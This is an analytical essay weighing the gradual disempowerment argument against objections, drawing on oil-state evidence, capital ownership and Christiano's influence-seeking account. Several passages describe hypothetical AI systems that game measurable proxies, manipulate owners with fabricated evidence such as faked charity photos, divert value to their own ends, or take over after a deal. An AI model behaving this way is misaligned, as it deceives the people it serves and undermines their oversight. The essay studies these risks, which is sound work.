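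Kulveit and colleagues use an example like the following to explain why people might see gradual disempowerment happening and still fail to stop it. A government tries to protect people's jobs by limiting automation. Companies that would profit from automation lobby against the limits and try to win over the public. If they succeed, they automate more and have more money to spend on the next campaign. The state might also use AI to influence culture, which would make it harder for people to organise against either the state or the companies.

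Kulveit complains that people often answer his concerns about one system by relying on another. If he says that people will lose their economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute wealth. If he says that the state may stop responding to citizens, they reply that democratic values will prevent it. If he doubts that those values will last, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but he thinks that the falling need for people weakens all three systems at once.

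As a hypothetical example, if each of the three systems had an even chance of failing people and the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in eight. That would rise to one time in two if a single cause decided whether they all failed or all held.

The systems can also help one another. A healthy state can regulate a bad economy, and a public that values human work can elect politicians who protect it. So the systems' dependence on one another doesn't by itself show that things will get worse. Kulveit and colleagues also need the common cause to reach that conclusion.

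*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spread begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. On this view, a misaligned culture leads to misaligned politics, then to bad regulation of the economy, then to faster adoption of AI, which affects culture in turn. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014, which is thin support for such a large claim.

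If the trouble began in culture, people might, as Bales suggests, keep their influence for a long time while AI systems shaped the values that guide how they use it.

None of this shows that the damage would be permanent. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, people often delegate decisions without giving up the power to change the goals, the rules or the people in charge. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests one way people could lose that power for good. People delegate to AI because it is more efficient, their own skills decline, and they become less and less able to resist or take the work back. In Morriss's terms, they would lose the ability to govern themselves as well as the ableness. But societies can sometimes relearn lost skills, and AI systems might be very good at teaching them.

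### From misaligned institutions to disempowered people

The sixth claim defines disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This definition combines two senses of disempowerment, because commanding resources is a matter of material welfare as well as influence. Marta can command resources but can't influence outcomes. A poor citizen of a well-run democracy is in roughly the opposite position, with little money but a vote that counts.

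A more important shift comes earlier in the same claim, where the misalignment of the systems leads to people being disempowered. A system is misaligned if it fails to produce what people want, while people are disempowered if they can't do anything about the results. A benevolent AI government might give people just what they wanted without ever consulting them, in which case the state would be aligned but people would have no influence over it.

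The order of events also seems to change. In the third claim, the systems drift because people become less able to align them, while in the sixth, people become disempowered because the systems drift. This makes sense as a loop in which people lose a little influence, a company or ministry starts to neglect them, and the neglect reduces their influence further, perhaps because the institution closes the office that handled their complaints. However, each step needs evidence, including evidence that institutions that neglect people go on to shut them out.

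*Who's in Charge?* describes the loss more precisely. As people are pushed out of central systems, they have fewer actions they can take to influence those systems and express their values through them. This is a loss of influence whether or not the systems treat people well.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome for each of the three systems.

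| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may grow richer, but their share of spending and decisions shrinks | People struggle to afford basic needs |
| Culture | AI produces and spreads most culture, which people may still enjoy | Culture works against people's basic interests and exploits their weaknesses |
| State | The state may provide excellent services, but citizens have little say in it | The state no longer answers to citizens and may take away basic freedoms |

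Relative and absolute disempowerment are different kinds of outcome, though their names suggest two points on one scale. Relative disempowerment concerns people's share of influence, while absolute disempowerment in the economy concerns their welfare, meaning whether they can get what they need. A famine in a world without AI could make everyone destitute even though people still held all the influence.

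The meaning of "absolute" also varies between systems. For the state, it covers the loss of basic freedoms, so it is partly about people's control over their own lives. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm because they would have so little part in decisions. The comparison fits the loss of influence well, but industrial farms also bring to mind crowding and slaughter, which are harms to welfare.

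If AI also composes most of the music Marta plays on her cello, she is relatively disempowered in all three respects but not absolutely disempowered in any of them. For her to move into the right-hand column, something would have to turn her small share into a small amount.

Duvenaud gives one account of how this could happen. He expects goods and services to get much better and cheaper in the short run. People may then enjoy their luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grows. Eventually something basic, maybe land or energy, becomes scarce. If people's incomes have risen tenfold by then but AI-run companies have bid up the price of land a hundredfold, people who could once easily afford a house and garden no longer can.

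### Lost potential and extinction

Kulveit and colleagues grant that people's quality of life might not fall below its present level, but they still count the outcome as a catastrophe because humanity would have lost its potential. If lost potential is enough, they don't have to show that people will become poorer, sicker or less happy than they are today.

Whether it is enough depends on how much human potential is worth and whether people must be in charge to fulfil it. Wiblin asked Duvenaud a similar question, whether gradual disempowerment would be bad because people on Earth would suffer or because the rest of the universe would go to waste. Duvenaud said the two were basically the same. He argued that if people stay in charge and flourish, they can decide what kind of future they want and then create it.

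This is a good reason to think that keeping influence would protect both people's lives and the wider future, but losing it wouldn't necessarily damage both. In Marta's case the people are fine, so any harm must lie in what humanity can no longer choose or become. Wiblin also suggested that machines might create something valuable that no human had endorsed. Duvenaud didn't think value is independent of what people care about, and treated a future in which people die but their desires are fulfilled as a strange corner case.

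Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could lead to extinction because it would be global and permanent, and because human flourishing takes a substantial amount of the world's resources. People who could never regain influence could not defend those resources if someone else wanted them. This would leave people vulnerable, but extinction would also require a competitor that wants the resources and that nothing restrains.

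Duvenaud imagines that a government or the wider economy might come to treat a family's acre of land as a criminal waste, because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings whom the AI systems consider more deserving. But he says that keeping humans alive might be very cheap and that AI systems might continue to respect property rights. He calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and doesn't claim to have a decisive argument.

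The two catastrophes could also happen at different times. Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when people die from an earlier point after which they have no realistic way out. Not long after the paper appeared, he quoted a researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away. People might live comfortably in between, so their comfort wouldn't show that they were safe.

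### What happens if people keep one thing

If AI becomes very capable but firms and states somehow still need people's work, implicit alignment stays in place, and nothing triggers the predicted decline in people's ability to align the systems. The fourth claim could still hold, because a gambling company that needs human staff could use AI to hook its customers more effectively. That would hurt people's welfare, but it would be far less serious than a permanent loss of influence. The cultural argument also partly holds, because ideas could come to spread without human minds even with full employment.

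If nobody needed people's work but people could still change what governments and firms do, then by definition they would not have permanently lost influence. The conclusions about lost potential and extinction would not follow either, because people could insist on keeping the land they live on and could change course if they disliked where society was going. They might use their influence badly, but that is a different argument. They would also need more than the wayward influence that Pettit describes, because humanity could still lose its potential if everyone's choices counted but together produced a future that nobody wanted, as the drivers' choices did in the traffic jam.

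Finally, suppose people lose both their economic relevance and their influence, but something guarantees them long, healthy and pleasant lives. That guarantee rules out extinction and poverty. People have still lost their influence, and they have also lost their potential if potential includes more than living pleasantly.

The argument is therefore that people lose influence mainly because they lose economic relevance. Culture is a partial exception, because people lose influence over it when ideas no longer need human minds. The harm is lost potential where Kulveit and colleagues describe prosperous people who no longer shape the future, and loss of welfare or life where they describe people who can't feed themselves. In their sixth claim, they describe disempowered people, then people who can't stay alive, and then call "such an outcome" an existential catastrophe without making clear which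 of the two they mean.

### Whether people would resist

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička disputes the process the paper describes, but not these distinctions. He also examines a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI add up to a collapse. He thinks both rely too much on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

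Jedlička also objects that in these scenarios the public is largely passive and AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. Past technological change was rarely so smooth. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Today, creative workers have gone on strike over AI, and some activists have gone on hunger strike. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

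Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union might soften the effects of job losses through its stronger labour protections and social security, while the Chinese Communist Party could use its control of the economy to slow or redirect deployment. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people start because they expect advanced AI. Such an upheaval might change how AI develops or stop its development, so a prediction of disempowerment could help to prevent it.

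Little of this addresses the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Jedlička disputes a premise of the fifth and sixth claims, that misalignment will build up and spread without enough opposition to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mainly give reasons why resistance might fail.

A defender of the argument can reply that resistance often works because the people resisting are needed. A writers' strike hurts a studio much less once an AI system can write its scripts. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. If Duvenaud is right about how governments would treat full-time activists, a revolt could even speed up the loss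 of human influence.

People might also not want to hear the warning. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a possible world in which most people treat anyone who raises the danger as attacking them, and choose AI systems that play it down. The paper also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and powerful AI to help them respond. Jedlička stresses that people respond to their interpretation of events, and he expects some of them to become loyal supporters of AI.

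The point about different countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment would be global, so it isn't enough to show that it would happen in most countries. They can argue that countries which keep people in charge will fall behind and eventually lose out to the rest. But a country can fall behind without being conquered or absorbed, and one with nuclear weapons and enough food might stay poor and independent for a long time.

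Jedlička grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before a sudden revolt interrupts them. If so, he and Kulveit and colleagues differ mostly about timing. Employers and armies would still depend on people if the revolt came in the early years, but might not if it came decades later.

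## Whether losing economic relevance means losing influence

The gradual disempowerment argument depends on the claim that people have a say partly because they can refuse to cooperate, and that refusing achieves nothing if nobody needs their cooperation. This is supposed to explain why a citizen's vote would stop mattering. There is evidence for the claim, but most of it concerns people who never had a meaningful vote.

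### What citizens can withhold

States have long needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this reliance did much to make states more inclusive and responsive. They think the same pressure affects dictatorships, and give the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where the need to invest in education helped bring about democracy after about two generations.

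Suppose a ruling party wants to cancel an election. It thinks there is a one-in-five chance that people would respond by striking and refusing to pay tax, which would cost the state $100 billion. The expected cost is $20 billion, so the party holds the election unless staying in office is worth more to it than that. Now suppose AI systems do most of the work and AI companies pay most of the tax, so the same revolt would cost only $5 billion. The expected cost falls to $1 billion, even though people are as angry and well organised as before.

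The party might still hold the election, because its members believe in democracy or because the courts would stop them from cancelling it. So anyone making the argument has to show that people's bargaining power is an important part of what keeps governments responsive, and that the rest wouldn't be enough without it.

People's labour has sometimes given them very little influence. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, takes an example from work by McInnes and colleagues on how technology shapes states. Bronze weapons were highly effective, but bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers had them, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later allowed states to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell.

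Farmers fed everyone in both periods, so the need for their labour can't explain the difference. But the number of people a ruler needed for war did change. If that is the reason, automating the army might reduce people's influence more than automating their offices would.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that states, corporations and other powerful organisations care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect whether the powerful stay in power, by voting or by credibly threatening a regime. Technology companies, for example, have given their engineers free meals and laundry because the engineers could easily leave for a competitor.

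Drago and Laine argue that when AI can do people's work, powerful organisations will lose their incentive to invest in people. They call this the "intelligence curse". Some critics reply that certain jobs are safe because customers will always want a human, as most parents would want a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well want one, but the state will have no incentive to fund the school.

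They compare AI to oil. Both take a lot of capital to exploit, are likely to be controlled by a few organisations, and let a state earn money without relying on its people. They expect AI to have the stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people to work in its ministries and oilfields, and it has a long-term reason to develop the rest of its economy, since oil runs out.

Drago and Laine also propose checking for the curse by looking at where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average state's revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign of the curse if governments came to rely on AI companies about as much as these two countries rely on oil.

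That would be a good measure of how much governments need people's taxes, but a poor measure of people's influence, as Norway's presence among the examples suggests.

The argument is also weaker for democracies than it first appears, because automation removes only the state's economic reason to care about people, who can still vote. Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't settle everything and that institutions change slowly. They think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they therefore have to show that elections would stop working once the state no longer needed its citizens' money or work.

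### What oil does to democracy

Oil states offer a partial test of whether losing economic relevance means losing influence. Economists call income from owning something scarce "rent", and a rentier state gets most of its money this way. Ross writes in *Politics of the resource curse* that Middle East scholars revived the concept in the 1970s to explain what was peculiar about the region's oil-producing governments. Ross also quotes the economist David Ricardo, who observed in 1817 that Spain and Portugal were among the most "beggarly" countries in Europe although they owned the great silver and gold mines.

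The term "resource curse" now covers both poverty, which Ricardo wrote about, and government, which the Middle East scholars wrote about. Drago and Laine mostly use it to mean that resource-rich countries do badly at raising living standards. In much of political science, it means that oil-rich dictatorships are less likely to become democracies. The first claim is about welfare and the second is about influence, and a country could have either problem without the other.

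The best-known challenge to the political version is *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo. They suspected that earlier researchers had mistaken the effects of other differences between countries for effects of oil. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differ in many ways besides oil, and some of these may explain why only one of them is a democracy. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarianism, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

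Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depended on the period. Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s. Oil could hardly have had much effect for most of that time, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) until 1918, and only four did so by 1949. From about 1980, however, oil producers were much less likely to become democracies. Countries below the $100 threshold became democratic at more than twice the rate of those above it. With a $500 threshold, the difference was fivefold.

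Andersen and Ross suggest that the change occurred because governments took control of oil profits. Foreign companies had previously kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Rulers could use this money to cut taxes and reward their supporters. Andersen and Ross think the money helped rulers withstand the wave of democratisation that swept other dictatorships in the 1980s and 1990s, though they admit that they can't prove this without better data on nationalisation.

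They also found a problem with Haber and Menaldo's analysis of individual countries. Haber and Menaldo classified only eight of the 53 resource-reliant countries in that analysis as possibly cursed, partly because most of the 53 had become more democratic over time. But countries without oil had become more democratic much faster, so the gains in the 53 don't show that relying on resources did no harm to democracy.

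I find Andersen and Ross's explanation more convincing, since it accounts for both sets of results.

The effect they measure is modest, though. They score how democratic a country's institutions are on a 100-point scale. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person, a large difference between countries, lowered the score over five years by about one point if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984, or perhaps 4.5% among the dictatorships.

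They believe these figures understate the true effect because the figures average together countries that were already democratic and countries that were not. Other studies suggest that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who similarly found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner likewise suggest that the political curse may exist only in certain times or places. They note that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while receiving large amounts of resource money, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

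The oil evidence supports the claim that rulers who don't need their people's money find it easier to deny them a vote. But the gradual disempowerment argument predicts that people in Marta's country will lose a vote they already have, and the oil evidence gives little support to that claim.

Oil wealth is a weak test of the prediction that people who lose economic relevance also lose influence. Norway's government, for example, gets roughly 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and it needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and fight. No democracy has been able to do without its citizens altogether, so there is no example of elections surviving in those conditions.

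### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

In 2024, Norway and Qatar each produced roughly $100,000 or more per resident, adjusted for prices. That year the monitoring group Freedom House gave Norway an almost perfect score for political rights and civil liberties, and gave Qatar about 25 out of 100. Norwegians can vote their government out, whereas Qatar's emir appoints the government and no election can remove him. Qatar's per-resident figure can mislead, because most residents are foreign workers, who typically earn far less than citizens and have even less political say.

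The economist Steinar Holden, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes, points out that when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. Its oil fund is now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norwegians had influence over the state before they had oil wealth, and that influence helped determine who benefited from the oil.

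A Qatari citizen is in some ways like Marta, with a high standard of living and little say in how the country is run. Gulf citizens show that people can live well for decades without much political influence, but not that this is safe in the long run. Their rulers also still need some of them as officials, soldiers and supporters.

Other oil states have treated their people terribly. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had slightly more than $8,000 in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same years, and most people remained in abject poverty.

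Some theories of the rentier state predict that rulers will buy people off with generous welfare, and others predict that rulers will neglect them and keep the money. Under both kinds of theory, people have little say. So oil states are better evidence that unneeded people will lack influence than that they will be poor.

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and write that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it turns a reasonable point about lost influence into a false one about welfare.

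Eibl and Hertog argue that most Gulf monarchies built welfare states in response to credible threats of revolt. By this explanation of Oman's generosity, ordinary people had some influence over the ruler even though he didn't need their taxes.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a state with advanced AI. Such a state could spot nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones might make an armed uprising hopeless. A ruler who had bought people off could also return to repression later. These are predictions, since no oil state has had this technology. But they fit the bronze and iron example, in which people had more power when rulers needed many of them to fight.

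Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to tax the use of AI models before those governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing makes sense, since people can bargain best while they are still needed. But as a government earned more from the tax, it would depend less on taxing people, and its finances would look more like those of an oil state. Norway's experience suggests that citizens can still keep their influence if they already control, as voters, how the government spends the money.

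### If people own the machines

The argument so far concerns people who live mainly by working. Someone who owns a data centre doesn't need a job to be influential. Tom Davidson bases an objection on this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that when AI takes over people's work, the income from that work goes to the people who own the AI systems, if the systems themselves own nothing.

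In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI did all the work and earned nothing, owners of capital would receive that 60% on top of what they already receive. Humans as a group would still get all the income, but a small fraction of them would get most of it.

Davidson thinks this holds up fairly well even if AI systems earn wages. Anyone can copy an AI system, so competition between copies might push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them with nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people. A commenter on the post objected that companies also face competition, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and build lasting advantages. Davidson accepted that wages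 probably wouldn't fall quite as low as computing costs.

He also answers the worry that owners who insist on approving every decision will lose to owners who don't. An owner can let AI systems make as much money as possible without overseeing them and still own the proceeds. This is a good reply as long as the systems pass the money on, but Christiano's influence-seeking argument gives reasons to doubt that owners would know if they didn't.

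Davidson makes a similar point about politics. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and perhaps dozens of people control them. If AI systems do what these people intend, the systems can warn them when they are on course to lose power. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would still compete so fiercely that they all lost power. He expects them to face the same choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and to have AI systems that help them reach agreements.

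He concludes that all humans could be disempowered even if researchers solve alignment, meaning they can get AI systems to do what people intend. But he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The guess is a ratio, so it doesn't establish how likely any of these outcomes is. If the alternatives had a combined 30% chance, for instance, total disempowerment with solved alignment would have a 3% chance.

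The number deserves little weight because Davidson spent a couple of days on the post and describes it as very rough. When he tried to make the strongest case for total disempowerment, he found it more convincing than he had expected, especially if AI systems are somewhat misaligned without actively seeking power. In one version, anyone who wants to stay competitive has to use AI systems that deliver a tiny bit of value to their owners and divert more than 99% to the systems' own ends.

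A coauthor of the gradual disempowerment paper replied with a route that needs no misalignment. People might knowingly accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which their AI systems take over and do as they please. Taking the deal would give them an advantage in the meantime, which would pressure everyone else to take it too. Davidson objected that they could instead hand over to AI systems that represented their interests. The deal's appeal therefore depends on whether systems that keep serving their owners are less competitive than systems that don't.

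### The aristocrats who owned the land

Beren Millidge gives a historical reason to doubt that owning capital is enough to preserve human influence. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, he compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled the political system and owned most of the capital, because most capital was land. Within one or two hundred years they went from dominating society to having a minor role at best, even though they had seemed ideally placed to profit from the huge investments that factories and railways needed.

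Landed families fell behind partly because the important kind of capital changed. Factories and mines gave much higher returns than farmland, and industrialists who started with very little overtook families who had owned estates for centuries. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital in the same way. Owners could try to protect themselves by investing in everything, but this is hard even now, since an ordinary index fund holds established companies and misses most start-ups.

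Investors also can't capture all the value their money helps create. Landlords knew what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly all the surplus, but they had little idea what a factory on that field would earn, so industrialists kept much of the gain. Millidge thinks independent AI systems would likewise keep some of what they produced, because human investors wouldn't understand the new businesses well enough to claim it all.

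Even small losses of this kind compound. Suppose human owners keep 99% of their share of the economy in each round of investment and growth, and AI systems gain the rest. After *n* rounds, humans hold 0.99ⁿ of the economy, which falls below half after 69 rounds. If they keep only half of their share each round, which is closer to what Millidge thinks established owners keep today, they hold about 3% after five rounds.

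They might still be getting much richer. If the economy grew tenfold in each of those five rounds, it would become 100,000 times larger, and owners with 3% of it would have about 3,000 times their original wealth. Millidge expects something like this, with most people living in great abundance while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

Readers of Millidge's post disputed the history. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, so the example counts against his claim. Another replied that we notice the families that survived and forget those that lost everything, such as the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. But even if all the heirs were rich, this would show only that they had kept their welfare. Millidge claims that they lost their power, which is true even of a duke who has a large house but no say over the government.

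A more serious weakness of the analogy is that the aristocrats lost their position to other people, so humanity's share of the economy was 100% both before and after the Industrial Revolution. Humanity as a whole would lose out only if AI systems could keep the wealth that human owners lose, and Davidson's objection assumes they can't.

Millidge is aware of this and recommends preventing the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He thinks there is little direct economic incentive to build such systems, since businesses want AI that does what they ask. But he expects some to appear eventually through mistakes, malice or a gradual increase in autonomy. His argument and Davidson's are therefore more compatible than the title of his post suggests. They mainly disagree about whether AI systems will come to own things.

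He has one argument that doesn't require AI systems to own anything. Shareholders usually have much less control over a company than its managers, who know more about it and care more about the details. AI managers would also be smarter and faster than the shareholders, so people might lose practical control long before they lost ownership. A commenter answered that aligned managers wouldn't exploit this advantage. The commenter argued that the aristocrats would probably have kept their position if they had owned, say, 80% of the capital and 80% of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them.

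### Relying on the state to protect owners

Marta's shares are worth something only if the state enforces her right to them. Jan Kulveit made this point in reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Property rights depend on the state, although people in Britain and America tend to think of them as very stable. Any plan to tax AI companies and distribute the money also depends on the state. If everyone lives on dividends or public payments, people rely on the state more.

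Davidson asked why people would have to depend on legal protection more than they do today, when their incomes already depend on the state enforcing the law. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said that being able to work limits the damage when that protection fails. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more next month, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Marta is in the pensioner's position. Economic relevance would have given her another source of income if the state failed to protect her property.

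Davidson proposes that the state use AI taxes to give everyone a single payment, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on the government choosing to pay them each year. The government would find it harder to cut that income quietly, because it would have to take property away instead of reducing a payment. People would still depend on the government, though, since it could repeal the law or seize the shares.

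Kulveit calls this a shell game, in which people expect each part of society to rescue the others. Davidson expects people's wealth to preserve their influence over culture and the state, but that wealth depends on the state. Millidge expects people's economic power to fade but their political power to last longer, with governments sharing out some of the surplus. Neither can assume that the system he relies on will be unaffected as people become less useful.

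Davidson replied that these systems all work reasonably well at the start, so they might keep one another working well instead. Who is right depends on how much each system relies on people being needed. The oil evidence suggests that established elections rely on this less than Kulveit supposes, at least while the state still needs people for other things.

Kulveit adds that people may own something in name but have no say in it. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name. Centuries ago the monarch had a large say in what was collected and could spend the money, but now he has practically no say. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. On this reading, the example looks more like a takeover than a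 gradual process, and human owners might also resist.

### Who would lose influence

Davidson's objection makes little difference to Marta. She has no more say in a country controlled by forty human owners than in one controlled by AI systems, and Davidson agrees that automation strongly tends to concentrate economic power. His tenfold estimate compares two outcomes in which most people lose their influence, so it gives no reason to think that most people would keep it.

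Humanity as a whole isn't disenfranchised in Bales's sense if forty owners still decide what happens, even if everyone else has lost influence. That loss isn't necessarily permanent, because the owners could decide to share their power, or rivals and heirs could force them to.

Drago and Laine's intelligence curse argument is that most people, not all, would lose influence. They expect humans to control the powerful organisations at least for a while, and those humans would gain influence as others lost it. Rulers of oil states likewise became more powerful when they no longer needed their people's taxes, so oil states aren't evidence of whether rulers would lose their own power to AI.

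The owners might lose influence too if AI systems acquired their own wealth, or managed companies in ways the owners couldn't understand or correct. Owners might also willingly give up their power in exchange for a century of comfort.

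## Christiano's influence-seeking argument

The owners Davidson describes keep their influence only if their AI systems pass on the profits and tell them truthfully how the money is being used. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano gives reasons to doubt that the systems will do either. He describes what he expects if researchers fail to solve alignment, though he thinks they will probably solve it well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

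### Getting what we measure

Part I of Christiano's argument starts from the claim that trial and error helps much more with some goals than with others. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and reuse the ones that work. Trial and error is much less help to Bob in deciding whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because somebody has to understand what her policies would do. Machine learning works largely by trying things and doing more of what succeeds, so Christiano expects it to help most with goals that people can measure quickly. For example, police can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and a pollster can measure how satisfied people say they are more easily than how well they live.

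Society's long-term course currently depends almost entirely on people thinking and talking about what they want. In a discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, a critique by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Christiano explained how this could change. Firms, governments and individuals have many different goals, and those whose goals are measurable can use AI to pursue them more effectively. They therefore succeed more often and come to control a growing share of resources. People continue to reason about harder questions, but their reasoning has less and less effect on what happens.

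Ngo doubted that pursuing crude targets gives a competitive advantage. He pointed out that a firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano replied that making money and surviving over the long term are also easy to measure.

One commenter on Christiano's post imagines an AI system that cuts reported crime by making the report form longer, a failure that people would soon notice and fix. Christiano agrees that such fixes would work for a while. But as society gets more complicated, he expects them to become too difficult for people, who would hand the work to AI systems that they had also selected by trial and error. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals would oppose large-scale attempts at reform.

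Ngo's best objection to Part I is that people can afford better checks when deciding whether to keep using a system than when training it, because training needs a huge number of cheap scores. A city that trained a policing system on weekly complaints could still pay for a careful survey of crime victims once a year, and the system would have little chance to learn to game the survey. Christiano replied that developers would look for training methods that also produce good results on the expensive checks, so the gap between the two kinds of measurement would be smaller than Ngo thinks. He put the chance that long-term results will be too expensive to train on at close to 50/50. If they are, Ngo's yearly survey remains a fairly independent test.

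### Wealth on paper

In one of his pairs of goals, Christiano contrasts increasing wealth on paper with increasing effective control over resources. He imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world. Eventually their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an impact.

Suppose Marta's shares do so well that she decides to pay for a music school in a poor town. Her AI adviser finds a charity, and she receives accounts, a grateful letter from the head teacher and photographs of children holding cellos. If the adviser is scored on her satisfaction, it has an incentive to produce the letter and photographs whether or not the school exists. We can test whether her money gave her any influence by asking what would have happened if she had chosen another town. If only the captions on the photographs would have changed,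 her wealth gave her no influence over where children learn music.

Marta could expose this fraud by taking a train to the town. She would find it much harder to check whether a research institute she funded had made AI safer, or whether a campaign she paid for had changed how officials apply a law. She would probably ask other AI systems, and they might also do best by telling her what she wanted to hear.

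Her money could still buy food, a bigger flat and a better cello. Wealth on paper can therefore give its owner real spending power but little effective control over anything beyond her own life. This matters for Davidson's objection because the owners he describes could keep their legal rights and receive every dividend without having the influence over society that he expects.

Christiano's example works only if investors can't tell honest advisers from merely persuasive ones. Some advisers would presumably be honest, and an investor who could identify them would have good reason to pay extra for their honesty, so competition among advisers would help her.

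### Richer for a while

Christiano writes that "people really will be getting richer for a while." He also says that "appear to be prosperous" is one of the easily measured goals that AI systems would be pursuing. So he expects real gains at first, and later systems that improve the signs of prosperity whether or not people are prosperous. He doesn't say when that change would happen. Well-informed people might reasonably disagree about whether things were going well, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

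The economist Robin Hanson read Christiano as predicting that AI would leave people far worse off. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson treats AI systems as agents in the economist's sense of someone you pay to act for you. An agent who knows more than you do can earn an extra "agency rent", as a mechanic does by charging for two hours' work on a ten-minute repair. Hanson finds it plausible that the losses from such rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI doubled what people got done, they might lose twice as much to their agents and still be much better off. He adds that economists usually find only modest losses even though they assume perfectly rational agents, and he suspects that a twelve-year-old queen would be better off with smarter advisers.

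Stuart Armstrong answered, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, that advisers sometimes depose monarchs, a kind of failure that economists rarely model. A participant in that discussion noted that it would be more informative to know whether child rulers lose their thrones more often than adult ones.

Davidson and Alexis Carlier consulted Christiano for their 2020 post *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*. He told them that he doesn't expect unusually high agency rents. Unless there is conflict, he thinks people would be better off in absolute terms, much as China's growth makes Americans richer. He worries that the rents would make AI systems collectively rich, because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future". This is very close to a fear that Hanson had said Christiano didn't hold, that AI systems would become richer and more influential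 than humans.

Hanson's reading was still fair. The phrase "for a while" suggests the gains will end, and Christiano lists extortion and theft among the things companies would eventually do to make a profit. Carlier and Davidson also found the original post unclear on whether people end up poorer.

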